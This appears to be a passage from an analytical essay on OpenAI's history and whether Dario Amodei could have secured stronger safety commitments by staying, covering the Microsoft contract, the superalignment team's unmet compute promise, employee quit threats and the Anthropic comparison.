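| Contract terms | Safety terms survive once both companies have signed them | OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the exclusion of AGI |
| Executives' conduct | The same executives mislead people about matters unrelated to Microsoft, and other executives resist the pressure better | Amodei describes intense commercial pressure at Anthropic too |

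Anthropic is the obvious comparison for commercial dependence because it has similar costs but different leaders and contracts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports an interview in which Amodei said the company, which had just raised $30 billion, was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He has also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we’re just going to lose and stop existing as a company". These statements are good evidence that different leaders still face commercial pressure, but weaker evidence that they give in to it, since Amodei also said that Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies.

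The contract's history is mixed evidence on whether better safety terms would have lasted. The companies changed the AGI exclusion until it covered very little, but Microsoft kept its approval rights for six years because it benefited from them. A better-drafted safety term might not have lasted unless someone had an equally strong reason to defend it.

Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi. Mira Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, Khaleej Times reports. Former director Tasha McCauley described OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", but even good rules would have failed if its leaders did not keep the board informed.

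These witnesses are less independent of each other than they look. Ilya Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots in his memo about Altman from Murati, and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Incentives could also explain some of Altman's conduct. According to thezvi, his changing statements about AI risk may have followed his incentives throughout, because OpenAI at first had to convince employees that it was an especially noble place to work. Another chief executive with the same staff and investor might have said similar things, but would not necessarily have denied the existence of a clause that a colleague was reading aloud.

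### The computing promised to the superalignment team

OpenAI's treatment of a later safety team is the best evidence of what Amodei might have faced. In July 2023 the company announced a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker estimated that this could be worth more than a billion dollars.

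For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share in the regular quarterly budget and routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker the real figure was between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial, as the magazine reports it, may cover only the hardware claim, not the percentage.

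The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it would have been 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. The same source said OpenAI could even have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. But Murati reportedly told Leike to stop pressing for the computing power because the commitment had never been realistic, so the company's leaders were probably not planning a large allocation in the fourth year.

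Kahn's sources disagree about when the safety team began having trouble getting computing power. Five said getting it became harder after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share, had voted for the removal and never returned to work. If these five are right, a powerful leader could protect a safety team, and Amodei might have done so. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. In that case, even Sutskever, who was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, could not get OpenAI to keep its promise, and Amodei would probably have done no better.

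Kahn's article does not suggest that Microsoft was involved in the refusals. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about them, and Murati helped make the decisions. The episode therefore supports the idea that products competed with safety for scarce chips, but not that Microsoft ordered OpenAI to favour products. A different contract with Microsoft would not have changed how OpenAI divided its own share of the computing power.

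Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". But by August 2024 nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). At the end of that year, Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. OpenAI carried on without them, which suggests that by then it did not need to keep its safety researchers.

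### When employees talked of quitting

Employees seem to have had more power earlier. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired, showed OpenAI's executives ways to avoid an international arms race in AI. Greg Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite, that OpenAI raise money by playing governments, including those of China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the New Yorker that the aim was a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to provide funding because it would be dangerous not to.

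Executives discussed this "countries plan" with at least one potential donor but abandoned it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman had always given more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed general ideas for encouraging countries to cooperate. But The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and interviewed several people involved. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had earlier said he heard of such a plan "from multiple people". His account is secondhand, so it adds only a little.

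If the New Yorker is right, OpenAI's leaders gave up a plan to raise money from governments when employees were ready to leave over it. That is evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. But the plan was easy to abandon. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates it to 2017, two years before Microsoft invested, and no government had yet paid anything. OpenAI was also small, and some programmers had taken large pay cuts to work there, so it needed them to believe in its mission. Giving up Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 would have meant losing the computing that many of the same employees needed for their research.

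By November 2023 the staff were using the same threat to help Altman. Hetzner (2023) reported that more than 500 people had signed a letter calling for his return, including Murati and even Sutskever, who had voted to fire him. Employees' threats can change a decision, but they help safety only if enough employees want the safer option.

Quitting also became more expensive. By 2024, departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company, and they would also lose it if they refused to sign. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. Someone with little equity in 2017 could threaten to leave much more easily than someone with very valuable equity.

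### What Amodei could have done

The following cases are reasoning, not findings. No document or witness can establish what people would have done in them.

If Amodei had stayed after December 2020 and argued against each decision he disliked, without threatening to leave, Altman could have kept him in charge of research, where they mostly agreed, and settled contracts and releases with other people. Altman could also have promised him a well-funded safety team and then not provided the resources. Microsoft would not have needed to respond, since it already had GPT-3 and its approval rights. Colleagues who trusted Amodei might have stayed too, and might have noticed when someone skipped a safety review. But his presence could also have reassured them that OpenAI was in good hands, helping Altman keep them without changing anything.

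Staying might have helped most when the board fired Altman in 2023. If Amodei had still worked at OpenAI, the directors could have appointed him instead of discussing a merger with Anthropic. Microsoft's veto over mergers would not have applied, though Satya Nadella could still have offered jobs to Altman's supporters. Some of the staff would have supported Amodei, but probably not enough to prevent a revolt.

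**He makes his team's support conditional in 2021.** The new investment that Altman was negotiating in February 2021 would have given Amodei a better opportunity if he had stayed a few more months. He could have said that his group would leave unless the new agreement exempted Charter mergers from the veto, or let OpenAI delay the release of a model it thought dangerous. The group was important, since KTVU counts seven former OpenAI leaders among Anthropic's founders. In a comment on an online forum, Lempel lists the heads of safety policy and interpretability among those who left, along with Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3.

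Altman could have put the demand to Microsoft, delayed until the money arrived, or let the group go. Microsoft might have accepted a joint review, because the companies set one up that year anyway. It would have had more reason to refuse an exception for mergers, because it could then have lost OpenAI's cloud business. Other employees might have supported Amodei, but some would have resented him for endangering the funding for their work.

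The group's departure is a rough test of this threat. OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving in December 2020, and Microsoft still agreed to invest up to $2 billion the following March, so losing him and his colleagues evidently did not ruin the deal. Altman could not have been sure of that beforehand, so the group might still have won something by threatening to leave, most likely a better review process. The threat would also have weakened over time. One of the people who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model kept rising and would soon make it too hard to start a competitor.

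Suppose Amodei had won a written exception in the 2019 partnership agreement, so that limited partners could not vote on a merger if the nonprofit's board decided that the Charter called for one. Altman could have accepted this easily, because he would have had no duty to propose such a merger and could have argued that no rival met the conditions. Microsoft could have refused, invested less, or asked for a guarantee that the merged company would stay on Azure. It might also have accepted the exception because such a merger seemed unlikely, then asked OpenAI to remove it in return for the $10 billion in 2023. Employees who cared most about the Charter would have been pleased, but anyone with a stake in the company would have had something to lose if the board ever used the exception.

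The exception would have done little for the November 2023 talks with Anthropic, since the talks had nothing to do with a rival nearing AGI. It would have helped only a board that wanted to merge for the reason given in the Charter and could persuade its employees to go along. The 2021 bargain looks more promising, because a right to delay a dangerous model could have been useful much sooner, including during the Indian test of GPT-4.

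### What others have concluded

Amodei thinks leaving was more effective than arguing. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if a new company puts its vision into practice and succeeds, others will copy it, and that this changes their behaviour more than arguing with a boss does. He calls this a "race to the top". His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He said Anthropic invested in it early and other companies then set up their own teams, partly because they did not want to look less responsible.

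This is plausible for research that companies can copy without giving up much revenue. It is harder to believe for something like a promise to merge with a safer rival, which could make them lose everything. Amodei also has an obvious reason to think founding Anthropic was the right decision.

Hao is more sceptical of both companies. She argues that Amodei's departure was about power as well as safety, and that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI only in style. In *Gods and Demons* she points out that much of OpenAI's commercial success came from work that began as safety projects, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Many people in AI safety felt that Altman had co-opted their work. Her account suggests that a company can use safety researchers' work and still ignore their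 advice, which would be a subtler way to sideline them than taking away their computing power.

Some critics within the AI safety community blame Amodei's group for speeding up AI development. They argue that the group pushed OpenAI to build GPT-3 faster than many colleagues wanted, published the scaling laws that showed competitors how to follow, and then founded another competitor. Hao reports that Amodei planned to scale up as fast as possible but delay the release to give OpenAI time to make the model safe. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of introducing it.

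On this view, Amodei's best chance to influence the Microsoft deal came before anyone drafted it. Hao writes that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won over Bill Gates just enough for the investment to go ahead. If the researchers had refused to build larger language models, Microsoft might not have invested.

Defenders reply that another company would soon have built such models, and that it was better for people worried about the risks to be in the lead. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, argues that if companies had moved more slowly at first, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have scaled up much more suddenly. He thinks avoiding this was worth more than the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed.

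The critics argue convincingly that the group sped up development, but their case that it was mainly responsible is weaker, since Sutskever, Brockman and Altman also wanted larger models. Google took years to respond fully, which counts against the claim that someone else would soon have done the same. If the critics are right, Amodei might have kept plenty of influence at OpenAI by continuing to make its models more powerful, while his safety demands went unmet.

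### One company, seen mostly by people who left

The three explanations are hard to separate using OpenAI's history alone, because Altman, the dependence on Microsoft and the weak safety terms were all present at once. An ideal test would compare laboratories with the same investor but different executives, or the same executives but different contracts. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is only a partial substitute, because Anthropic's founders designed it in reaction to OpenAI and started with a reputation for safety and a good idea of what had gone wrong.

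Amodei's departure also changed OpenAI. The superalignment team had to rely on Sutskever's standing in 2023 partly because several other senior people who cared about safety had left in 2020. If they had stayed, the team might have had more allies and been hurt less by losing one. OpenAI would also have had one fewer competitor, and perhaps less reason to hurry. The team's treatment may therefore be partly a result of the split. If so, safety-minded leaders would have fared better without the split than the team did.

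The people who describe OpenAI from the inside are not typical of its staff. Those who left usually did so because they thought they could no longer achieve much there, and their accounts explain why. Those who stayed had to consider their jobs and equity before criticising the company, and Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously. Some of those who stayed may have thought that doing so was effective. They could have persuaded a colleague to run another test or drop a risky feature, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it, because a cancelled release leaves much less of a record than a resignation.
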